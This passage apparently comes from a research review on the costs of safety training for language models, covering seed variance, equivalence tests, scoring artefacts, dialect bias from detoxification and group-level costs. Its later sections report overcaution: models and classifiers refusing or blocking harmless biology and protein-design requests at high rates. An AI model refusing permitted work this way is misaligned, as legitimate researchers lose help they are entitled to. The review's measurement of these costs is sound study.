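Each of those averages covers five benchmarks, which hides some of the variation. If the five scores varied independently and by equal amounts, each would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 to 1.6 points. If only one benchmark varied, its standard deviation would be 2.0 to 3.5 points. Occasional failures are also easy to miss with only three seeds. If one run in ten fails, all three runs will succeed 73% of the time.

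In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used five seeds to train a model that reconstructs a text from another model's activations. They applied DPO to improve the reconstructions and measured the gain within each seed. The score for recovering a text's overall meaning rose by 8.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 across seeds. Of the six kinds of text, Wikipedia articles had the smallest gain, and that gain varied more relative to its size.

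| Experiment | Runs | Measure | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, RoBERTa-large on RTE | 5 | One benchmark | 18.2 |
| Dodge and colleagues, BERT on RTE | 625 | One benchmark | 6.9 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, Greek reasoning | 3 | Mean of three subjects | 4.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues, DPO | 5 | Gain within each seed | 1.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, GRPO on the 7-billion model | 3 | Mean of five benchmarks | 0.5 |
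| Dodge and colleagues, BERT on SST | 225 | One benchmark | 0.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues, RoBERTa-large on QQP | 5 | One benchmark | 0.07 |

The amount of training data explains part of the difference. SST and QQP have large training sets, while RTE has a small one. But Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.25 between training set size and the spread across 13 tasks, and Mosbach and colleagues removed most failures without adding any data. The number and size of the training steps may therefore matter more.

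The variation between training runs also depends on the kind of score. The Greek model's logic score depended heavily on when the model answered "unknown", so a small shift in that tendency could change many answers. An average over several benchmarks is less sensitive to such a shift.

Another possibility is that training gives more consistent results on what it rewards directly than on everything else. Every reasoning example in the Greek experiment pushed the model toward Greek, and all three runs learned the habit. Only about 9% of the reasoning examples were logic, and results on logic varied most. Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs rewarded correct answers but not short ones, and the standard deviation of answer length was about 12% of the mean, compared with less than 2% for accuracy. The results on disclosing failure fit the same pattern. BERT's failed runs don't, since BERT failed at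 the task it was training on, but in those runs training never got started.

If this explanation is right, the cost of a safety constraint could be one of the less predictable results of training. Safety data reward refusals and careful answers, but they don't reward the model for keeping its skill at translation or algebra unless the developer mixes in other material. No experiment described here tests this directly.

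### Runs with and without a constraint

Very few researchers have trained the same model with and without a safety constraint on matched seeds. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* comes closest, comparing 20 matched pairs of Qwen2.5 1.5B runs. One run in each pair had a penalty for moving away from a reference model, applied only to answers that were well formed but wrong. The penalty substantially reduced the variation in how often models disclosed their failures. This result is about safety behavior, and the penalty was narrower than an ordinary KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the cost on other tasks varies between runs.

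A constraint can also increase variation, as persona steering seemed to do in Kaczér and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, although they used only three seeds. The two experiments suggest that a constraint can change the spread of results as well as their average. A penalty that lowered the average score by one point but prevented an occasional 20-point failure might be worth using for its reliability alone.

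Matching seeds can make a cost estimate more precise. If σ₀ is the standard deviation of scores without the constraint, σ₁ is the standard deviation with it, and ρ is the correlation between the two scores in a pair, then

standard deviation of the cost = √(σ₀² + σ₁² − 2ρσ₀σ₁)

Suppose both standard deviations are 4.4 points, as in the Greek experiment. The cost then has a standard deviation of 6.2 points if the scores in a pair are uncorrelated, and 2.8 points if their correlation is 0.8.

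Whether matched seeds produce such a correlation depends on the training. Zhao and colleagues started each DPO run from the model that the same seed had produced in the previous stage, so the two models being compared shared most of their training. The BERT starting values that did well on all four tasks also suggest that luck can carry over from one kind of training to another. In reinforcement learning, where a tiny change in arithmetic can make two runs diverge, using the same seed may create little correlation. Matching seeds would then do no harm but would not make the estimate more precise.

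A failed run without the constraint can be as misleading as a failed run with it. If the unconstrained run in a pair happens to fail and scores 40 points lower as a result, the constraint will appear to have a large benefit in that pair. If both scores are published for each pair, along with the difference, readers can see which run failed.

### Failed runs that developers discard

If a developer tests a model, finds that it has failed and trains another, users never receive the failed model. The failed run can then be counted as an expense for the developer rather than a cost to users. This kind of selection is common. For example, BERT's creators restarted fine-tuning several times on small datasets and kept the model that did best on held-out examples.

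Replacing failed runs may cost little for small models. If a share *f* of runs fail and testing always catches them, a developer needs 1/(1 − *f*) runs on average to get a good one, or 1.05 runs when one in twenty fails and 1.67 when two in five fail. Dodge and colleagues found that poor runs often fell behind early, so a developer can stop many of them before paying for the whole run. For a very large model, even one extra run may cost too much. Customers of an automated fine-tuning service may also pay for only one run, so nobody compares its result with another's.

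Discarding a bad run works only if the developer tests for what went wrong. In the low Greek run, accuracy outside logic was within about two points of the other runs, so a developer who tested only mathematics and common sense could easily have released it. The unusual number of missing answer lines would have warned only a developer who counted them. Similarly, choosing a model by its solve rate would do little to avoid one that rarely discloses its failures.

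Selecting models by the wrong measure can favor worse ones. Pollanen tried 13 values of β, the penalty strength, with LLaMA 2 7B. Across these values, the margin that DPO trains a model to increase had a correlation of −0.91 with the margin on the logic questions. A developer who picked the model with the largest DPO margin would therefore have tended to pick one that was worse at logic. These models differed in penalty strength rather than seed, but the same mistake is possible when choosing between seeds.

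Discarding runs also distorts published costs. Dodge and colleagues' best RTE run scored 77.3%, while an earlier paper reported 70.0% with the same model and setup but different seeds. A researcher might train five models with a constraint, keep the best and compare it with a single unconstrained run. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the best of five will be about 5 points above average, and the published cost will be about 5 points too low. Using separate questions to choose the model and to report its score wouldn't fix this, because the chosen model may really be better than a typical one. The researcher would also have to choose the best of five unconstrained runs.

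Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the field's published record as the small fraction of runs that worked. To the extent this is true, readers can't estimate a failure rate from published scores, however many papers they collect. They would also need to know how many runs each developer started, how many it discarded and what test it used to reject them.

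## Tasks, runs and test items measured together

Few studies have measured how a cost varies by task, by run and by test question in the same experiment. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a small model eight times with different seeds and tested every run on the same three tasks, with 160 questions in each. Yuan also decided in advance how large a loss would count as negligible. The training data contained no safety examples or refusals, so the results don't measure the cost of a safety constraint, but a researcher could use the same method to measure it.

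### The model and its training

Yuan's model answers questions about the financial reports that American companies file with their regulator. Yuan made the baseline by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 862 examples of this work. Yuan then trained the baseline with DPO on 549 pairs of answers, changing only a LoRA add-on in 8 of its 32 layers.

In 378 of the pairs, the preferred answer was an analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected answer was a shorter version without the numbers and dates. In the other 171, both answers were instructions to a software tool, and the rejected one named the wrong tool. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the analyses and their shorter versions, and they are much easier to tell apart than the answers in most pairs that human raters see.

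DPO can succeed while making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one becomes less likely faster. To prevent this, Yuan added a term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer likely. Training minimizes

−ln σ(*m*) − 0.5 × (log-probability of the preferred answer), where *m* = 0.5 × (*w* − *l*)

Here *w* and *l* are the changes in the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers since the start of training, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). All log-probabilities are averages per token. The margin *m* grows as the model separates the two answers.

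By the end of training, the preferred answers were about as likely as before, and at least 96% of the margin came from the rejected answers becoming less likely. Yuan didn't train any runs without the extra term, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the term reduced the damage to other skills.

Yuan tested three skills:

- Extraction: the model reads a passage and returns the company's stock symbol, the section of the report and the filing date.
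- Tool calls: the model writes a structured instruction that names a tool and supplies details such as the stock symbol.
- Routing: the model sorts a question into one of five categories by answering with a fixed label.

The DPO pairs included tool calls but no examples of extraction or routing.

### Testing whether a cost is small

An ordinary significance test can show that a cost exists, but a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that there is no cost, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a large one. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends an equivalence test for showing that a difference is negligible. The researcher sets a limit, such as 5 points, and tests two hypotheses, that the true cost is at least 5 points and that the true gain is at least 5 points. If the researcher can reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that the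 true difference is smaller than 5 points.

This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the cost lies entirely between −5 and 5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests, one for each limit, allows a 5% chance of error. Suppose the measured cost is 2 points. With a standard error of 1, the interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so the cost is above zero but below the limit. With a standard error of 3, it runs from −2.9 to 6.9, so the data can't show that the cost is above zero or that it is below the limit.

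Drug regulators have long used such tests to compare two versions of a medicine, but the tests are rare in research on language models. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs about as well as the original. None had a numerical limit set in advance.

Yuan's limit was 5 points, or 8 of the 160 questions. To pass, a task had to meet three conditions:

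- The 90% interval over runs had to stay within the limit. With eight runs, this interval is the mean cost plus or minus 1.895 × *s*/√8, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs.
- The 90% interval over questions also had to stay within it. Yuan calculated this interval by drawing 160 questions at random from the test, with repeats allowed, and doing so 10,000 times. Each question kept its results from all eight runs.
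- At least seven of the eight runs had to be within the limit individually.

The interval over runs estimates how much the mean would change with new seeds and the same questions, while the interval over questions estimates how much it would change with new questions and the same seeds. Yuan planned to report that the training had preserved the model's abilities within 5 points if all three tasks passed, and to report each task separately if any failed.

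### Results by task and run

The table gives the number of questions lost in each run, so a negative number is a gain.

| Task | Correct before, of 160 | Run 0 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 | Run 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 156 | 0 | 5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 4 | 6 | −4 |
| Tool calls | 158 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Routing | 150 | 47 | 27 | 57 | 49 | 51 | 72 | 39 | 44 |

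In percentage points, the costs and intervals were:

| Task | Mean cost | 90% interval over runs | 90% interval over questions | Runs within the limit | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 0.55 | −0.98 to 2.07 | −0.86 to 1.80 | 8 of 8 | Passed |
| Tool calls | 3.52 | 2.47 to 4.56 | 1.95 to 5.31 | 7 of 8 | Failed |
| Routing | 30.16 | 24.66 to 35.65 | 25.47 to 34.92 | 0 of 8 | Failed |

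Neither interval accounts for new seeds and new questions at once. Adding the two variances for extraction, which if anything overstates the uncertainty, gives an interval of roughly −1.6 to 2.7 points. That is still well within the limit, so the evidence that extraction stayed within it is good. Tool calls narrowly failed to meet the limit. The model almost certainly got worse at them, but the true loss could be slightly above or below 5 points.

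The mean loss over the three tasks is 11.4 points, which is far from the loss on any of them. The runs also ranked differently on different tasks. Run 1 had the smallest routing loss and run 5 the largest, but they tied for the smallest loss on tool calls, so a developer who chose a run by its tool calls could have picked either.

Yuan acknowledges that the 5-point limit was a judgment. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing the limit on the smallest effect that would matter, which depends on what the model is for. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also uses a limit of 5 points, and checks whether its conclusions hold at 3 and 7. With Yuan's data, tool calls would pass at 7 points. At 3 points, extraction would fail because two of the eight runs lost more than 3 points, although both intervals would still fit within the limit. Routing fails at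 all three limits.

Yuan suggests that performance on routing fell most because the task requires only a label, while most of the training pairs favored long prose. But extraction also requires a short, fixed format and had no training pairs of its own. Its performance may have held up because at least 81 of its 160 questions involved a company and report section that had also supplied a training pair. Three tasks are too few to tell these explanations apart, or to test Young's geometric explanation.

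### Damage and recovery in routing

Routing accuracy fell from 93.8% to an average of 85.2% in the first 20 of 180 training steps. It reached 58.7% about halfway through, when the margin was about 3, and then recovered slightly to 63.6%. The final scores ranged from 48.8% to 76.9%, so a developer who trained once could have reported a loss of 17 to 45 points.

Yuan concludes that "the damage is reproducible; the recovery is stochastic." Every run was badly damaged, and the change in score from the halfway point to the end ranged from a further loss of 3 points to a gain of 16. But the depth of the damage also varied, with halfway scores ranging from 44.4% to 65.0%, and run 5 finished last mainly because it had fallen furthest. Yuan's description fits the other seven runs better, since their halfway scores were within 11 points of one another.

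Even the partial recovery is less encouraging than it looks, because only one of the model's two kinds of mistake became less common. Invented labels, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", fell from 19.6% of answers at the halfway point to 10.6% at the end, but valid labels that were wrong rose from 21.7% to 25.8%. Forcing the model to choose one of the five valid labels would therefore recover at most about a third of the final loss.

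### Repeated losses on the same questions

Across the eight runs, the model lost 45 correct answers on tool calls. It gained none, partly because the baseline had only two questions wrong. The losses fell on 17 questions, and five of those questions accounted for 28 losses. The model lost the same question in seven of the eight runs, and two others in six runs each. In 35 of the 45 cases, it named the right tool but gave the wrong stock symbol.

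The task failed because of this clustering. Eight runs of 160 questions give 1,280 answers. If these were independent, the standard error of the cost would be about 0.5 points and the 90% interval would run from about 2.7 to 4.4, which is within the limit. But there are only 160 different questions, and some are vulnerable in almost every run. Keeping the eight answers to each question together doubles the standard error to about 1.0 and raises the upper end of the interval to 5.31, which is above the limit. Narrowing the interval would require more questions, because more runs would have little effect.

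In other experiments, the runs are the larger source of uncertainty. Singh compressed four models with two methods, using five seeds to choose the sample text that guides the compression. For all four models, the seed changed accuracy on MMLU more than the choice of questions did. On the math problems of GSM8K, the seed and the choice of questions had similar effects. Which method did better depended on the seed in five of the eight combinations of model and test. Researchers can't know in advance which source will be larger, so they need to measure both.

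Singh also calculates how many questions an equivalence test needs. The number depends on *d*, the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the true cost is zero, a single run has about an 80% chance of passing when

number of questions ≈ 8.6 × *d* / *L*²

where *L* is the limit written as a fraction, such as 0.05 for 5 points. Singh uses 6.2 in place of 8.6, which gives only about a 60% chance of passing, because the result has to avoid both ends of the range. In Singh's collection of compressed models, the typical disagreement with the original on MMLU was 14%. At that rate, a limit of 5 points requires about 480 questions, 2 points about 3,000 and 1 point about 12,000. Yuan could manage with 160 for extraction because each run disagreed with the baseline on only about 3% of the questions.

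### Fixing the rules before seeing the results

With a limit of 6 points instead of 5, tool calls would have passed all three conditions. A researcher who had already seen the results could choose 6 and give a plausible reason for it. Pre-registration prevents this by having researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect the data. It began in clinical trials and later spread to psychology. In machine learning, *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) traces it to a 2020 workshop whose reviewers assessed each experiment's design before there were any results.

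Experiments on language models involve many such choices, and trying another one is easy. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether an irrelevant number would pull language models' estimates toward it, and repeated the test under 2,430 combinations of model, wording and analysis. The estimates moved strongly toward the number under some combinations and strongly away from it under others. Vaccaro therefore recommends that researchers also disclose their pilot runs and decide beforehand how they will treat malformed answers.

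Yuan disclosed two pilot runs, which used seeds 0 and 1. Because the training is exactly repeatable, Yuan largely knew the results for those seeds when fixing the plan. In the other six runs, the mean costs were 0.21 points for extraction, 3.33 for tool calls and 32.50 for routing, and each task's verdict did not change.

The timing of the plan is harder to check. According to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, researchers should post the plan where others can find it before they see any outcomes. Yuan dates the final plan to June 18, 2026, but first made the files public on October 18, after the experiment. No outside service recorded the June date, so readers have to take Yuan's word for it. It is somewhat reassuring that Yuan reported unfavorable results. Two of the three tasks failed, and a separate prediction about the training margins was wrong.

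A plan can also be vague or mistaken. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* points out that strictly following a plan can lock researchers into a faulty analysis. Yuan's plan didn't specify whether a loss of exactly 5 points was within the limit. Run 4 lost eight tool calls, or exactly 5 points, and Yuan counted it as within. Counting it as outside would have left only six runs within the limit, but tool calls had already failed because of the interval over questions.

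### Scoring errors that look like a cost

In Yuan's first pilot run, extraction accuracy seemed to collapse halfway through training. The scoring program required an exact match with the correct text, and the model had begun to write the section of a report as "1" instead of "Item 1". Of the 72 answers marked wrong, 69 were right apart from this change. Yuan rewrote the scoring rule to accept both forms before finalizing the plan. In the eight main runs, average accuracy at the same stage was 61.6% under the old rule and 98.8% under the new one.

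Whether the change is harmless depends on the user. A person would understand either form, but a program that looks up sections by the exact text "Item 1" would fail. About 9% of the final answers still used the short form. If the baseline rarely did, extraction would have failed to meet the 5-point limit under the old rule. The strict score is more useful to a company whose software needs the exact text, while the lenient score better measures whether the model can still find the right section.

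More runs don't remove this kind of error, because it can affect every run in the same way. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all 12 Greek reasoning models they checked seemed to have lost about 3 points on common-sense questions. When they asked 300 of the questions again and requested only the letter of the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

They also measured how often a missing answer line affected the score. Their released Qwen model scored 83.3% on Greek mathematics, compared with 92.9% for the original, an apparent drop of 9.6 points. Among answers that included the requested line, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%. This comparison could understate the real loss if the model left out the line more often on hard problems. On common-sense questions, the same restriction narrowed the gap only from 6.6 points to 4.0.

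The program that extracts the answer from a model's text can affect the model's score more than training does. When Singh changed only this program, one small model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their own program misread numbers written in the Greek style, where "17.500" means seventeen thousand five hundred. It marked five correct answers wrong, and it could also mark a wrong answer correct by reading "3,5" (three and a half) as 35.

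A developer can catch many of these errors by reading a sample of the answers that changed from right to wrong and by scoring the baseline with the same program on the same day. Switching every test to a simpler answer format is riskier. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked the original model to answer logic questions with only a letter, it scored 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

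## From tasks to people: who bears the cost

Yuan's model lost 30 points on routing and almost nothing on extraction. An analyst who used it only to sort questions would have had a much worse tool, while a colleague who used it only to find filing dates would have noticed little change. The cost to a group of people therefore depends on what they use the model for. If *w*(*g*, *t*) is the share of group *g*'s use that task *t* makes up, and *c*(*t*) is the task's average cost over runs, then

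*c*(*g*) = Σ *w*(*g*, *t*) × *c*(*t*)

Suppose a hospital gives one model to 950 administrators and 50 interpreters, and each person sends the same number of requests. The numbers are invented.

| Task | Cost | Share of administrators' use | Share of interpreters' use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | −1 | 60% | 10% |
| Drafting email | 0 | 39% | 10% |
| Translating | 20 | 1% | 80% |
| Cost to the group | | −0.4 | 15.9 |

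The average cost over all the hospital's requests is 0.4 points. Administrators gain slightly, and interpreters lose almost 16 points.

The shares should describe what people did before the constraint, or what they would like to do. If the interpreters gave up on the model's translations and used it equally for summaries and email, applying the formula to their new habits would show a gain of half a point.

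The formula also assumes that a task has the same cost for everyone who does it. That fails when two groups ask for the same thing in different languages or dialects. Each group *g* then needs its own cost *c*(*g*, *t*), and the gap between groups *g* and *h* splits into two sums:

*c*(*g*) − *c*(*h*) = Σ [*w*(*g*, *t*) − *w*(*h*, *t*)] × *c*(*h*, *t*) + Σ *w*(*g*, *t*) × [*c*(*g*, *t*) − *c*(*h*, *t*)]

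The left-hand sum is the part of the gap that comes from doing different tasks, and the right-hand sum is the part that comes from getting worse results on the same tasks. In the hospital, the whole gap is in the left-hand sum. For speakers of a minority dialect, much of the gap may be in the right-hand sum.

### Detoxification and dialect

The clearest early evidence on dialect comes from detoxification, which trains or steers a model away from insults, slurs and threats. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2. They tested the detoxified models on harmless tweets in African American English, equivalent tweets in White-aligned English for comparison, and harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

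They measured perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to a text. One method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations. It raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger detoxification also widened the gap between dialects. Before detoxification with a method called GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. At GeDi's strongest tested setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

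Perplexity probably overstates the practical damage, because GeDi's default setting for generating text makes perplexity nearly infinite. But human raters also found a gap when they compared continuations from GPT-2 and its detoxified versions for 50 prompts in each dialect. When they judged which continuation stayed on topic, they preferred GeDi's half as often for African American English prompts as for White-aligned ones.

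Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labeled comments that all four methods relied on. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so words for those minorities appear often in the toxic examples. A classifier trained on these comments treats the dialect and the words as signs of toxicity. This differs from the harm that pruning and differential privacy do to rare cases, because more examples with the same faulty labels would not fix it.

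Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered the training data instead. They removed web pages that a classifier scored as likely to be toxic, then trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. The strictest filter kept 22% of the pages. It raised the model's loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) by 0.17 on the test pages least likely to be toxic and by 0.9 on those most likely to be toxic. The filter was largely meant to cause the second increase.

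The loss also rose more for text about women than about men, and more for African American English than for White-aligned English. Before filtering, the model had nearly the same loss on sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), so the filter created the gender gap. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. A developer therefore can't predict which group's loss will rise most from which group had the highest loss before filtering.

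A small increase in loss doesn't prove that a filter is harmless. Suppose a filter checks finished answers and lets through at least a share ε of the texts on every subject. It can then reduce the probability of any text by at most a factor of ε, which for a text of *n* tokens raises the loss per token by at most

−ln(ε) / *n*

If the filter blocked 99 of every 100 texts about women, the loss on a 100-token text would rise by no more than 0.046. Welbl and colleagues therefore warn that although large gaps in loss can reveal bias, small ones can't rule it out.

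The models in both experiments are now very old, but more recent work finds a related bias in the reward models that guide RLHF. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared reward models on paired texts in the two varieties. The models matched human preferences about 4% less often on African American English, and they often scored it lower. They also favored replies in mainstream English when the prompt was in African American English. A language model trained on these scores could pick up the same bias, though the size of the effect would depend on the rest of its training.

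*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) also reports that filters still remove a disproportionate amount of the dialect from pretraining data, and that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets.

### Biased forgetting

Training can also take away protection unevenly. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, trained Llama 2 7B on a safety task and then on a capability task, or the reverse, with three seeds for each pair. In one safety task, ToxiGenQA, the model judges whether a statement about a minority group is toxic. Another, BBQ, tests for social stereotypes. The capability tasks were grade-school science (ARC) and two sets of common-sense questions.

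When safety came last, the model kept most of its capability in six of the nine pairs, with losses of about 1 point or less. In the other three it lost between 7 and 17 points. When safety came first, later training often erased much of it. Ung and colleagues define biased forgetting as a group's loss minus the average loss:

biased forgetting(*g*) = loss of safety accuracy for group *g* − average loss of safety accuracy

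| Safety task | Capability task that followed | Average loss (points) | Extra loss for the worst-affected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGenQA | Science | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| ToxiGenQA | Common sense | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| ToxiGenQA | Common sense 2.0 | 38.1 | 10.1 |
| BBQ | Science | 43.5 | 4.5 |
| BBQ | Common sense | 46.9 | 2.1 |
| BBQ | Common sense 2.0 | 13.5 | 4.4 |

After science training, the model's accuracy on statements about Muslims fell by about 14 points, twice the average. Muslims were also the worst-affected of the 13 groups after both kinds of common-sense training. The largest gap, 10.1 points, is less informative because average accuracy had fallen to 53% on a two-choice test, which is close to guessing.

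Picking the worst of 13 groups exaggerates the gap, since some group will do badly by chance. The result for Muslims is less likely to be due to chance because it was repeated. But the three experiments used the same safety task. Ung and colleagues also started the second stage from the best safety-trained model, so a quirk of that model could have carried over.

These results show who loses protection when a developer adds capability, but the science and common-sense questions have no group labels, so the effect of added safety on each group's capability is unknown. In these experiments, retraining on just 5% of the original safety data restored nearly all of the lost safety accuracy.

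### Harmless requests in different languages

Speakers of different languages can get different results from the same safety training. Yoon and colleagues measured this by translating 300 harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, from English into five other languages. They used another language model to compare each safety-trained model's answers with those of a version whose refusals they had removed. Their "safety cost" is the share of comparisons that the version without refusals wins, so 50% means the two are equally helpful.

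| Language | Safety cost, average of three released models (%) | Safety cost, matched pair trained from scratch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 31.6 | 57.9 |
| Chinese | 35.8 | 41.5 |
| Thai | 41.2 | 39.5 |
| Korean | 44.3 | Not measured |

For the released models, the cost is higher in the other languages than in English, as Yoon and colleagues emphasize. But it is below 50% in all four languages, so on average the judge preferred the safety-trained models even in Korean. In these results, speakers of other languages still benefited from the safety-trained version, but less than English speakers did, although the edited models are an imperfect baseline.

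The matched pair avoids that problem because both models had the same training except for 20,000 examples. For one model these were safety data in English, and for the other they were ordinary instructions in several languages. In this pair the cost was largest for English speakers, and English was the only language in which the model without safety training won more than half of the comparisons. Which group bears the largest cost therefore depends on the model and on the language of its safety data.

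Counting refusals would have missed much of the difference. On the requests closest to real danger, the cost followed the refusal rate. On the other two sets, the safety-trained and edited models refused at nearly the same rate in most settings, and the gap came mainly from answers that were less practical or covered less. The judge seems fairly reliable on this point, since native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese chose the same winner as it did in 88% to 93% of the comparisons that neither they nor the judge called a tie.

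Whether a model refuses can also depend on the request's subject and how the user is described. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which models refused harmless requests connected with particular nationalities, religions or minority identities, and others in which refusals changed with the persona in the prompt.

### Refusals in biology

Biologists are unusually exposed to wrongful refusals, because much of their ordinary work resembles work that could help someone build a weapon. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models on 398 biology requests that a model should refuse from the general public and 144 that it should answer. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless requests, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. These two models also had the highest refusal rates on the dangerous requests, at about 96% each.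 Their mistakes clustered in subjects close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous, such as general questions about virology or biosafety.

A narrower test gives a much higher rate for the same model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026), from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, tested 19 models on requests for help with protein design. When the request concerned a harmless human protein, Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 91.5%. Most of the others refused less than 7% of the time, and several almost never refused, so nearly all of the strictest models' refusals count as a cost.

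The rate also depended on the kind of protein work. The table pools four Claude models and covers only harmless human proteins.

| Task | Refused (%) |
|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's structure | 10.1 |
| Designing a laboratory protocol | 25.0 |
| Writing analysis scripts | 27.0 |
| Designing a protein that binds to another | 33.9 |
| Designing a new protein | 39.2 |
| Designing a sequence | 48.3 |
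| Designing an enzyme | 83.6 |
| Making a protein more stable | 100 |

Each row is based on three to nine different prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between the highest and lowest rates is very large. The group formula converts this difference between tasks into a difference between people. Suppose one scientist spends 90% of their requests on structure prediction and 10% on enzyme design, and another does the reverse. The models would refuse the first scientist about 17% of the time and the second about 76%, although both study harmless proteins and would call themselves protein scientists.

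Researchers now use language models to run chains of design software, and Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step stops the whole chain.

Both benchmarks cover models from the first half of 2026, and such results go out of date quickly. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July, the share of dangerous requests that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 had fallen by 15 and 12 percentage points.

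### Small overall rates and large local ones

Developers often protect a model with a classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks the ones it scores as dangerous. A false positive is a harmless request that it blocks. If a profession sends a share *s* of all requests, and a share *k* of all false positives falls on it, then

false-positive rate in the profession = *k* × overall rate / *s*

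Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of all requests, biologists send 0.5% of all requests, and 90% of the wrongly blocked requests are theirs. The filter then wrongly blocks 18% of biologists' requests (0.9 × 0.1% / 0.5%) and about 0.01% of everyone else's. The overall rate of 0.1% is correct, but it is far below the rate for biologists and about ten times the rate for everyone else.

The longer a project is, the more likely it is to be blocked at least once. At a rate of 18%, and if blocks were independent, a biologist who needed ten answers would have an 86% chance of being blocked at least once. In practice, blocks are concentrated in particular topics, so some biologists would rarely be blocked and others would be blocked at nearly every step.

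In 2026, Anthropic intentionally launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It expected many false positives but judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and the block allowed it to release the model to people in other fields. Blocked requests went to Opus 5, an older, less capable model. In August, Anthropic said an update had cut these biology fallbacks by about 85%, The Next Web reported in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. The update would let through more questions about symptoms and lab results, so the original block had probably affected clinicians and patients too.

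The rate that remains after an 85% cut depends on the starting rate. If nearly every biology request fell back at launch and people kept sending the same number of requests, about 15% would still fall back after the update, some of them correctly.

A fallback costs less than a refusal. If a filter sends a share *f* of a group's requests to a weaker model, then

cost to the group = *f* × (stronger model's score − weaker model's score)

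where both scores are for the requests that fall back. With *f* at 18% and invented scores of 80 and 65, the cost is 2.7 points. If the filter refused those requests outright, so that they scored zero, it would be 14.4.

Individual accounts illustrate these costs but don't show how common they are. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who uses leading models for bioengineering and calls the daily experience "one of frustration". In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a biologist argues that refusals do more harm to scientists in Brazil and other countries where laboratory supplies and computing power are already scarce. If so, each refused request sets those scientists back more, and the group formula would need to include more than the number of requests.

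Security researchers face a similar problem, but there is less evidence of it. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an expert who asks for code to analyze a vulnerability. A model may refuse, or it may help without checking whether the expert has permission to test the system. It would be better to ask the expert about permission, but tests that score a single answer may miss that response. The example doesn't show how often models wrongly refuse security researchers.

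### Intended and unintended costs

A constraint's cost is intended when it stops someone from getting help the developer meant to withhold, such as instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, and unintended when it blocks or weakens help the developer would have been happy to give. An expected cost can still be unintended. Anthropic knew its launch filter would block legitimate biologists, but this was a side effect of stopping others.

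A report that counts every refusal as a cost would make a model look worse for refusing to help with a weapon, but one that counts only obvious mistakes would leave out many people doing legitimate, sensitive work. This choice matters a lot for the requests in *RefusalBench*, which come in sets of three. Each set describes the same design task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a still more tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. All three requests could be part of legitimate research.

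| Model | Refused, harmless proteins only (%) | Refused, all three risk levels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 90.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 75.0 |
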